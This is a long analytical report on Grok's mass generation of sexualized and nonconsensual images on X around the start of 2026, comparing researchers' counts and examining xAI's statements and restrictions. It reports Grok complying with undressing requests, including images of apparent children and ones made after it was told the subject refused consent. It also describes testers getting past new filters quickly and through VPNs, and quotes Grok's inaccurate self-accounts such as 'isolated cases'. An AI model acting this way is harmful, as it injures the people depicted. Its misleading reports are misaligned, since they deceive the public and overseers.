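Outsiders could count these pictures because @Grok posted them publicly. Several groups tried between December 31 and January 22, and their results range from about one sexualized image a minute to about 190. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. The center put the total at about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. None of these counts includes the pictures people made privately on Grok's website or app.

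### Two small counts

Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images, published the earliest count in *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025). Copyleaks said its staff briefly browsed the photo tab of Grok's X account on December 31, looking for sexualized pictures of what seemed to be real women, with no clear sign of their consent. They found roughly one a minute. Copyleaks called this conservative but did not say how many images its staff looked at or for how long, so the count is better evidence that such pictures were easy to find than of how many there were. It is the only one of these counts whose criteria included consent.

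Reuters counted requests instead of images. In ten minutes around midday Eastern time on January 2, X users made 102 public attempts to have Grok edit people into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, and the others included a few men, some celebrities and politicians, and a monkey. Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied another seven times, for example by stripping a woman only to her underwear.

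The 28 successes are a minimum, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and in at least one case the reporters could not tell whether Grok had complied. Grok did not necessarily refuse the other 74. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale of the surge.

### What share of Grok's pictures were sexualized

AI Forensics, the nonprofit that studied who was tagging @Grok, also collected about 20,000 images that @Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested them. Bouchaud then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognizable public figure.

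Fifty-three percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those showed people who appeared to be women. Only 6 percent of all the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or little-known influencers.

Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions. A check of that size would reveal a serious fault in Gemini's classifications, but it could easily miss an error of five or even ten percentage points. "Minimal attire" also describes only clothing, so it would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and a picture that a swimwear model requested of herself.

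The New York Times used a much larger sample and asked a narrower question. Conger and colleagues took 525,000 images from January 1–7, used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to classify pictures as sexual or not, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's image posts contained sexualized imagery of women. Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts from X, had counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between December 31 and January 8. Applying the 41 percent estimate to that count gives about 1.8 million sexualized images of women. This assumes that December 31 and January 8 resembled the seven days in between, which seems reasonable.

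The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. If 53 percent of Grok's images showed someone in minimal attire and 81 percent of those were of women, then about 43 percent of all the images showed a woman in minimal attire. The Times found 41 percent, using different software and images from mostly different days. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the definitions differ and most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge that followed Musk's bikini post. Still, the agreement is good evidence that around two in five of the pictures @Grok posted at the turn of the year were of this kind.

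Both studies relied on software to judge the images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), a study of AI-generated portraits, cautions that software that detects sexual content tends to flag women more often than men. Software with that bias could count some harmless pictures of women as sexual and miss some sexual pictures of men. The Times reporters' manual review would have caught the most obvious mistakes.

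### The "84 times" comparison

Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, analyzed what @Grok posted over 24 hours on January 5–6. She counted about 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. She also calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images overall were sexualized. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have posted about 161,000 such images in one day. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* gives 6,700 as the total for the 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24.

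Oh also compared Grok with other sites. Bloomberg reported that "the other top five websites for such content averaged 79" new undressing images an hour. The widely repeated claim that Grok made 84 times as many comes from dividing its 6,700 an hour by 79, which gives almost 85. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot took 79 to be the combined output of all five sites. If it is instead the average for each site, the five together made 395 an hour and Grok made about 17 times as many. Bloomberg's wording fits either reading, so "84 times as many as the other five sites combined" is not a safe claim.

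Grok was far ahead on either reading, but the two figures may also cover different kinds of image. Grok's includes pictures that were only suggestive, while the figure for the other sites is for "AI undressing images". Nudify apps that send pictures privately to the customer leave no public post to count, so Oh's figures are evidence of where people posted this material publicly, but can't establish what share of all AI nudification took place on Grok.

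### Working through the Center's three million

The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok had publicly posted on X and extrapolated from it to the rest. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the Center's definition of "sexualized". It covers realistic images that show a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids, so an image of a person standing on a beach in a bikini would count if it were realistic.

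The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. In the sample, 12,995 images were sexualized, and 101 of those showed people who were likely children. The Center's estimates for everything Grok posted were 3,002,712 and 23,338. Working backward from these numbers gives a total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X:

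- Sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.98 percent, and 64.98 percent of 4.62 million is about 3.0 million.
- Sexualized images of likely children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505 percent, and 0.505 percent of 4.62 million is about 23,300.

The Center's total looks sound. It is about 220,000 higher than the Times's count of 4.4 million, but the Center's period began two days earlier. Tweet Binder counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before December 31, so 220,000 in the last two of those days is plausible if use was already rising.

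A different random sample of 20,000 would have given slightly different results. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The interval for all sexualized images is 64.3 to 65.6 percent, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The interval for images of likely children is 0.41 to 0.60 percent, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images, which is much wider in proportion because it is based on only 101 pictures. "Roughly 20,000 to 30,000" would be a fairer summary than 23,338.

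These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the Center's software labeled every sampled image correctly. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that this software was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 95 percent on a measure called F1. F1 combines the share of flagged images that really belong in the category with the share of images belonging there that the software flags. A program can score 95 percent whether it flags too many images, flags too few, or makes both mistakes equally often.

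If the score applies to the "sexualized" label, labeling errors could move the estimate by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times as much as the sampling error. If the software caught every sexualized image but also flagged some harmless ones, about 90 percent of its flags would be correct and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If every flag was correct but the software missed about one sexualized image in ten, the total would be about 3.3 million. "About 3 million" is still reasonable as a round number, provided one accepts the Center's definition.

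Three million images in 11 days averages about 11,400 an hour, or 190 a minute. The estimate for children works out to one image every 41 seconds. Grok posted far fewer images on the first two days, December 29 and 30, than on the days after Musk joined in, so the overall average overstates the early rate and understates the later one. Accounts differ on the end date. Conger and colleagues give January 8, which makes 11 days counting both the first and last. Engadget gives January 9, which would make 12 days and reduce the average to about 10,400 an hour.

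The Center is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023, claiming that it broke the law when it collected data from X for a report on rising hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the Times, using separate software and a narrower definition, also found well over a million sexualized images.

### Why the totals differ

Converting the counts to hourly rates makes them easier to compare. AI Forensics estimated proportions but no total, so it has no rate.

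| Count | Dates | What it counted | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Sexualized pictures of seemingly real women, with no clear sign of consent | About 60 |
| Reuters | January 2 | Bikini requests that Grok fully or partly met | At least 170 |
| Oh | January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying pictures | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31–January 8 | Sexualized pictures of women | At least 8,300 |
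| The Center | December 29–January 8 | Sexualized pictures of anyone | 11,400 |

The first two rates are low mainly because people counted the images they saw, and nobody browsing a photo tab can keep up with thousands of pictures an hour. The other three counts used large collections of posts, and their rates are within a factor of two of each other.

The Center's estimate is higher than the Times's partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. If women made up 81 percent of the Center's sexualized images, as they did in AI Forensics' sample, its figure for women alone would be about 53 percent instead of 65 percent, still above the Times's 41 percent. The Center also included all swimwear, which probably explains some of the remaining gap, and the Times described its estimate as conservative.

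Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. She found a higher sexualized share than the Center, 85 percent against 65, but fewer sexualized images per hour. If her 85 percent applied to the day she studied, Grok posted about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. Tweet Binder's total averages about 20,400 an hour. Oh's collection may have missed many of Grok's posts, which would make her hourly figure too low. This seems more likely than a quiet January 5–6, since X's head of product wrote on January 6 that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

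Definitions matter even more when people compare Grok with other sources of deepfakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual fakes of people they name. Over 41 days from late January 2026, they found 24,105 such images and videos, or about 590 a day. The Center's estimate for Grok comes to about 273,000 a day. But the researchers first discarded every image that their software did not classify as sexually explicit, which would probably remove many of Grok's bikini pictures. The Times's comparison with Mr.DeepFakes has a similar problem, because that site hosted sexual videos rather than pictures of people in swimsuits. At its peak in 2023, it had 43,000 deepfake videos of 3,800 people. Grok's output was much larger than either site's, but much less explicit on average.

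Whichever total is used, nobody has measured how many of the pictures lacked consent. The Center did not examine the requests, Engadget notes, so its 3 million includes edited photos of unwilling women, pictures that creators requested of themselves, and invented people whom Grok drew from a written description. Almost all replies that tagged @Grok came from someone other than the original poster, so consent was probably uncommon among edits of other people's photos.

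The second is how many people the pictures showed. A complete count of the images would include more than 100 of the photographer Evie, so there must be fewer victims than nonconsensual images, perhaps far fewer.

### How researchers judged age

Gemini judged that 2 percent of the 20,000 images in AI Forensics' analysis, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. These people were ["not necessarily in minimal attire"], according to a footnote in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Bouchaud checked the 2 percent by hand and found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of Grok's images of children showed children under five. The group's cutoff also included people who looked exactly 18, who are legally adults in most countries, although its later brief shortened the description to "under 18".

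Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15 percent, less than a third of the Center's 0.505 percent. Chance alone can't explain a gap this large. The Center used a wider definition that also covered sexual poses and fluids, and most of its images came from the days after December 31, when users were asking for more extreme edits. The two groups may also have differed in how they told teenagers from young adults.

It is hard to tell from a picture which side of that line a person is on. In Bouchaud's sample the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men, and 92 percent of the women looked under 30, so many of them looked only a few years above the cutoff. If the software's estimates were off by three years, equally often in each direction, the count of minors would be too high, because far more of the women look 19 to 21 than 16 to 18. Age is even harder to judge in an edited picture, because the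 model has generated the body and may have altered the face.

Human review can correct some of these errors. According to Red Hot Cyber, the Center's researchers checked every image that the software had flagged as showing a child and kept those in which the subject was clearly a minor. This should have removed most of the adults, but it could not recover children wrongly labeled as adults unless the researchers also searched the other images. If the remaining errors are mostly missed teenagers, the true number of sexualized images of minors is higher than the Center's estimate of 23,000. That estimate excludes cartoons. The Center separately estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style pictures of children, mostly anime.

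On January 15, 29 percent of the sampled images that appeared to show children were still accessible on X. If the same share of the estimated 23,000 such images was still up, about 6,800 remained. Engadget reported that anyone with an image's direct URL could still open it even after the post was gone.

### Why "appears to be a child" is not a legal finding

In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, the Center's spokesperson said the 23,000 images "appear to depict children". That wording is accurate, and weaker than calling them "images of child sexual abuse". AI Forensics likewise says it offers no legal assessment.

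The counts of children should be treated with caution, partly because researchers judged age by appearance, while a court may need evidence of a person's real age. A 17-year-old who looks 20 is legally a child but would probably be missing from these counts, and a 19-year-old who looks 15 might be included. Investigators may be able to establish someone's real age by tracing the original photo, but nobody can determine it from an anonymous image in a sample of 20,000.

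The Center counted any child in swimwear or underwear, while the legal tests for CSAM differ between countries and often require something more, such as a sexual act or a sexual focus on the child's body. Some of the 101 pictures the Center examined would surely meet such a test, and others might not. The other 23,237 pictures in its estimate of 23,338 are a statistical inference. That is a sound basis for judging the scale of the problem, but a prosecutor has to prove that particular images are illegal.

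The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material and works to get it removed, does assess individual images. According to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), IWF analysts found sexual and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark web forum said they had made with Grok Imagine. They concluded that the images would count as CSAM under UK law, but were less certain about their source, saying only that they "appear" to have come from Grok. The Center knew that Grok had posted the images it studied, but had not assessed them against the law.

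The two organizations' totals should not be compared, for the same reason. The IWF counted material that its analysts had found and judged individually, while the Center estimated how many pictures fit a much broader description. In all of 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The Center's estimate for Grok, which covers 11 days, is nearly three times as high.

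### The 800 items from Grok's website and app

The pictures people made outside X were often far more explicit than those made on X, and researchers saw only a small part of them. According to heise, when someone pressed the "share" button on Grok's website, the result got its own web address, and Google indexed some of these addresses. People could then use Google to find material that its makers apparently thought was private, including realistic sexual videos of well-known women, some with added blood.

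AI Forensics recovered about 800 of these items, and Wired reported on its analysis on January 7. Almost a tenth, or fewer than 80, showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. These are much more serious than the bikini pictures that made up most of the count on X, and more likely to meet a legal definition of CSAM, although that judgment again rests on how old the people looked.

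The 10 percent figure does not apply to everything people made with Grok Imagine, because the 800 items were not a random sample. Someone had to share each one, and a search engine or archive had to keep it. People who share such links may have more extreme tastes than the average user, or may be trading material with others who do. But users with the most to hide may never share anything. Nobody can tell from these 800 links which effect is larger.

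AI Forensics later examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported the items that seemed to involve minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organization that handles reports of illegal content. This larger collection is also a weak basis for estimates because it isn't a random sample. Only xAI could randomly sample what people made in private, and it has not published a count from such a sample.

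## What Grok, xAI and Elon Musk said

Grok generated the first widely reported apology for the pictures because a user asked for one. On December 31, 2025, someone on X told the chatbot to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026). Grok produced a short letter of regret about an image it had posted on December 28 of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16, in sexualized clothing. The letter attributed the image to "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

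On January 1 another user asked whether Grok had made such pictures of minors. Grok replied that there were "isolated cases" and that improvements were under way, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. On January 2 Grok's account posted the line that journalists quoted most: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) quotes a post in which Grok warned that xAI could face "potential DOJ [US Department of Justice] probes or lawsuits".

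### Why Grok's posts are weak evidence

Many outlets reported these posts as a confession. The Present Age documented that Newsweek's headline said Grok had apologized and CNBC's said Grok had blamed "lapses in safeguards". User Mag lists The Hill, The Guardian and Ars Technica among other outlets that quoted Grok as apologizing. The Daily Beast attributed the admission to X itself.

A language model writes text that plausibly follows from the request, so it writes an apology when asked for one, whatever anyone at xAI thinks. Other users showed this in replies to the letter. One asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off." Others asked for the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. I see no reason to treat the apology as xAI's position but not the non-apology.

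The "lapses" line is a harder case because it reads like a company statement, and no one is known to have asked Grok for a confession. But in another post that day, Grok attributed its information to "recent reports from sources like The Guardian", according to Mediaite's *Musk’s Grok Says It Created Images Of ‘Minors In Minimal Clothing’*. Grok was apparently summarizing news reports, and journalists then quoted its summary as confirmation of them.

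The posts were also unreliable. The phrase "isolated cases" is hard to reconcile with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of likely children. Techdirt notes that four days after the promise of urgent fixes, Wired saw Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

Musk had already cast doubt on Grok's explanations. When X briefly suspended the chatbot's account in August 2025, users asked Grok why, and it gave at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo. One was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports. The April version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026)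 similarly warns users that Grok may produce incorrect output "that does not represent xAI's views". Those terms cover Grok's website and app. X's own terms govern Grok on X, but xAI makes the model in both places.

xAI's staff have sometimes used the Grok account for real announcements, so a post there could be written by a person or generated by Grok. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic comments, xAI published a statement on the account that began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok", CBS News reported. Grok most likely generated the January line. It began "As noted", which suggests a reply in a conversation, and nobody at xAI seems to have confirmed writing it.

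The prompted letter was right about at least the date. Grok gave December 28 as the date of the image of the two girls, and X and xAI later told Canada's privacy commissioner that they had become aware of the problem that day. The companies' statement is much better evidence of what they knew than Grok's letter is.

### What people at the companies said in their own names

In the first days, xAI said nothing and Musk said almost nothing, according to Futurism's *Buck Stopper*. Conger and colleagues noted that on January 6 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted about the site's record engagement but did not mention the images.

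In April, Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs work in the Americas, sent a signed letter about xAI's CyberTipline reports to Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. US companies must use the CyberTipline to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Fernández acknowledged that the center had told xAI in late 2025 that the company's reports lacked details that would help police. He wrote that by January 10 xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information, and that every report in 2026 had included the added data.

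He did not explain how Grok came to undress people. Still, this is a real admission by the company, because a named official described a specific failing to a senator who could check the account with the center.

Devin Kim, a former AI engineer at xAI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim says he was about to present safety issues to the company's leaders. If he is right, one of xAI's own engineers had warned it about safety three months before the edit image button appeared.

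### "Legacy Media Lies" and the warning to users

xAI answered "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked about sexualized images of children. RNZ's *Elon Musk's Grok under fire after complaints it undressed minors in photos* (2026) reports that AFP received an automated reply, which AFP quoted as "the mainstream media lies". Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* shows that xAI was still replying this way after the mid-January restrictions, when reporters asked detailed questions about their own tests of Grok.

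On January 2, Grok's account posted a promise of urgent fixes, while xAI's press address sent an automated reply calling the reporting lies. Neither was a considered answer from a person, and the automated reply was a poor denial because nobody has to read the question before it goes out.

On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He added "We're not kidding", according to IBTimes UK's *'Not Kidding'*. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that X's Safety account quoted his post and repeated the warning, extending it to anyone "using or prompting" Grok. X's Global Government Affairs account posted the same text, with a promise to remove illegal material, permanently suspend accounts and work with the police where necessary. The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal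 content, permanently ban offending users* connects this to an order that India's government had issued on January 2.

The warning applied only to illegal content. A bikini edit of an adult is not clearly illegal everywhere, so many people making the pictures could reasonably have thought the warning did not apply to them. X also did not say in the warning that it would change the tool.

### Musk's jokes and denials

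The day before that warning, Musk joked about the trend. He posted laugh-cry emojis in response to AI edits of famous people in bikinis, including himself, and to a user who compared their feed to a bar full of women in bikinis, Reuters reported. According to Techdirt, he also shared a post making fun of the undressing requests, in which someone had asked Grok to put clothes on a scantily clad woman. The jokes were about celebrities and the trend in general, and Musk may not have seen the worst pictures by then, but his posts could have suggested to users that X would tolerate such requests.

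As pressure grew abroad, Musk accused the UK government of censorship. A Lawfare article that distinguishes the legal meaning of "censorship" from the ethical one lists Britain among the countries that pushed back hardest. The accusation would have some merit against a block on all of X, which would cut people off from a great deal of lawful speech. It has much less merit against a demand that xAI stop Grok from digitally undressing strangers, because Musk and other users could still say what they liked. A bikini picture mocking a politician is a harder case, but most of the people in the pictures were not public figures.

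On January 14 Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." In the same post, which ForkLog reproduces, he added that Grok makes images only when users ask and "will refuse to produce anything illegal". *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content* (Etyang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that "hacking" of Grok's prompts could sometimes produce something unexpected, and said the company fixed such faults immediately.

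Musk's denial covered only what he knew about naked images. A picture of a girl in transparent clothing or a tiny bikini might not count as naked, and such pictures made up most of the reported images of children on X. Etyang went further than Musk did by paraphrasing his post as a claim that there was "literally zero" evidence of illegal images of minors.

Even read narrowly, Musk's claim of "literally zero" was doubtful. The Internet Watch Foundation had found topless images of girls but could not be certain that they came from Grok. Its finding does not prove Musk wrong, but it was a good reason to investigate before making the claim. His mention of hacking doesn't explain much either, since many of the successful requests on X were undisguised.

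Later that day Musk said that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in line with R-rated films on Apple TV. He called this "the de facto standard in America" and said it would vary elsewhere with local law (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). By excluding real people, he conceded that Grok was not working as intended when it undressed them, even when a user asked it to.

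X's Safety account posted a more formal statement the same day, announcing new limits on editing pictures of real people and saying the company continued to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* contrasted that statement with Musk's repeated mockery.

### The statement of November 23, 2026

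The company was much firmer ten months later, when Oregon and Virginia sued. "Protecting children is non-negotiable," it said in a statement that X's Safety account posted and a spokesperson sent to Newsweek. In the statement, which Silverman quotes at length, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or generated, and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on X or in Grok. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, contrasted the serious tone with Musk's laughter in January.

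The company also conceded more than Musk had, acknowledging that "bad actors found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier this year". It did not say how many images resulted or whether any showed children. It said it had "acted promptly", but X introduced its first restriction 12 days after the companies learned of the problem, and announced the ban on revealing edits of real people five days after that. The Center's entire count period falls within those first 12 days.

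In the statement, the company also said it uses classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to check every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterward. That is the right design, but the company described it in the present tense and did not say whether these checks existed in December 2025 or, if they did, why they missed so much.

### Is the user responsible?

In its November statement, the company blamed users for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and it has acted on that view. In July, xAI sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Under xAI's April terms, users also accept liability for "User Content", which includes whatever Grok generates for them. The October version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*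 (2026), uses the company's new name and adds "We are not responsible for User Content". X added a similar rule to its own terms, effective January 15, according to Roboin.

The company is right that users are responsible for what they ask for, and Musk was correct that Grok does not produce these pictures unprompted. Someone who picks a stranger's photo and asks Grok to undress her has chosen both the victim and the harm. People rarely blame a camera maker for a voyeur's photos. Techdirt, which is scathing about Musk, also thought people were underestimating the legal risk to users who made such requests in public.

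But a camera maker never sees what its customers photograph, whereas xAI's systems received every request, generated every picture and could have refused at either point. X's comparison with uploading fails for the same reason. Someone who uploads an abusive picture already has it, and the site only hosts it. With Grok, the user supplied a written request and somebody else's photo, xAI's model made the abusive picture, and the chatbot's account published it under the woman's post.

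The claim about circumvention covers only some of the cases. Disguising a request is evidence of the user's bad faith, but Reuters saw Grok comply when a user asked outright for a very transparent bikini on a woman who had photographed herself in a mirror.

The user and the company can both be at fault for the same picture, so blaming the user doesn't clear the company. The terms of service can settle which of them should pay the other, but a user's promise to accept liability does not repair the harm to the woman in the photo, who did not ask for the picture. The April terms also give xAI the right to publish and display users' output for almost any purpose, while leaving responsibility for it with the users.

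xAI wanted the police to pursue users, which requires finding them first. According to Silverman, Oregon's complaint cites data given to Congress and says that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI sent to the CyberTipline beginning in 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. The reports should have improved in 2026 if the fuller ones Fernández described work as he says, but xAI was still correcting its earlier reports when the surge in images began.

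## The restrictions on image editing and whether they worked

X first limited the tool overnight between January 8 and 9, 2026. Anyone without a subscription who tagged Grok to ask for a picture now got a reply that images were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe. But any X user could still use the edit image button, and Grok's website and app still made images and videos for free, Gold reported for CNN in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*. Free users could also ask Grok for images in a private chat inside X, according to The Verge's collected coverage, *X grok ai deepfakes* (2026).

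Free users therefore lost only the public reply. They could still make the same picture, but they had to post it under the woman's photo themselves. This helped somewhat the women who had been finding these pictures in their mentions, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

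### What a paywall changes

X's paywall checks only whether the user has a subscription and, if so, passes the request to the model. Unless xAI also changes the filters or the model, a subscriber who asks Grok to undress a stranger gets the same picture a free user would have got before the paywall.

Charging money can still reduce abuse, because some people won't pay for a cruel joke and those who do leave payment details that the police could use to trace them. xAI wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). But verified users had made 22 percent of @Grok's images in the AI Forensics sample from before the change. If they carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, @Grok would still have made about a fifth as many images.

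Virginia argues in its November lawsuit that the paywall did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). Existing subscribers were already paying, so X gained new revenue only if people subscribed to keep making images. Rankin does not say how many did.

### The drop in public images

Sexualized images became much rarer in @Grok's replies. AI Forensics repeated its analysis on January 13–14 and found that fewer than 10 percent of @Grok's images showed someone in minimal attire, compared with about half in late December. Conger and colleagues also found that the undressing images declined after the paywall but did not stop, according to The Verge's summary of their analysis.

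xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on January 8, the same day as the paywall, xAI also stopped the @Grok account from answering requests that would produce sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. This filter would explain the AI Forensics result better than the paywall alone. The paywall should have reduced the number of images but left the *share* showing people in minimal attire about the same, unless subscribers had much tamer tastes than free users. Users may also have been losing interest in the trend or moving to the private routes, and the AI Forensics figures can't separate these causes from the new filter.

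Suppose @Grok's output fell to the 22 percent that verified users had been making, and the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from 53 percent to 10 percent. Together, these changes would have cut the number of such pictures @Grok posted to roughly 4 percent of its earlier level (0.22 × 10/53).

X itself estimated a much smaller reduction. In March it told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. The two estimates may differ because X counted fewer kinds of images. It had told several women that bikini pictures of them broke no rules, so it may never have counted most of the images that disappeared. In that case, the remaining violations would have included more of the worst pictures.

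### The January 14 announcement

On January 14, X's Safety account announced two new rules. The first prohibited anyone, including subscribers, from using the @Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The second was a geoblock. In places where pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing are illegal, it stopped users from generating them through the @Grok account or the Grok chat inside X.

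X did not say which places the geoblock covered. It also left itself to decide whether a bikini picture of an adult was illegal in each one, which is a difficult question in many countries. Because a geoblock depends on the location of the person making the picture, it doesn't protect a woman who lives where such edits are illegal from a stranger who lives where they are legal.

Neither rule mentioned Grok's website or app. The companies later told the Canadian commissioner that on January 14 they had extended the @Grok protections to all users of the chat inside X, the website and the app. If those protections had worked as described, Grok should have refused reporters' test requests over the following two weeks.

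### What the testers found

Testers mostly still got sexualized images from Grok after the restrictions were announced. On the evening of the announcement, reporters from The Verge used a free account on the Grok app to generate revealing images of a person in a bikini. Journalists at The Guardian turned photos of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and could post the results on X with no sign of moderation, according to a report by Diciu for the British radio station LBC. The Verge got around the new filters in less than a minute in the UK, and Virginia alleges that users openly shared ways to do this while the companies were slow to respond.

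On January 26, nearly two weeks after the announcement, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) described a test using photos of a reporter who had agreed to it. Grok produced pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the free app and in the tool for verified users on X. The request produced such pictures from a device in the UK, and again when a virtual private network made the device appear to be in Belgium and in the United States. So the geoblock either did not cover this kind of picture in the UK and Belgium or did not work there.

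Grok's responses to the testers stated that it had not identified the person in the photo and therefore treated the edit as fiction. Grok's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable. But if xAI's system worked that way, it gave the least protection to people who weren't famous, because Grok could not recognize them.

These tests show that the block could fail, but not how often. The best evidence on the failure rate comes from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up stories in which the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented.

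The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 percent, between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a male colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent. Grok made the pictures, and it kept making them after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying.

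In a second round, on January 27–28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 percent. Reuters could not tell whether the drop from the first round came from a change by xAI or from chance. Even if nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten with samples of this size.

Grok did not produce the requested picture in 24 cases across the two rounds, but it rejected the request as inappropriate in only seven. In others, it returned an error message, gave no answer or made a picture of somebody else.

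The reporters' warnings make these results more damaging to xAI, because a request for a bikini alone leaves consent unclear, while the reporters told Grok outright that the subject had not consented. xAI's December instructions to Grok did not list nonconsensual sexual images of adults among forbidden activities, and the results are what one would expect if xAI had still not closed that gap.

Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. The technology to block these requests therefore existed in January 2026. The reporters did not ask any of the chatbots for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test does not measure how well Grok blocked those requests.

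### Photos of men

In early February a reporter for The Verge uploaded photos of himself fully clothed and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Grok put him in revealing underwear and various bikinis. It did this for free in the app, in the chat inside X and on the website, where he did not need an account. When he tried photos of women who had agreed to the test, Grok refused to put them in bikinis.

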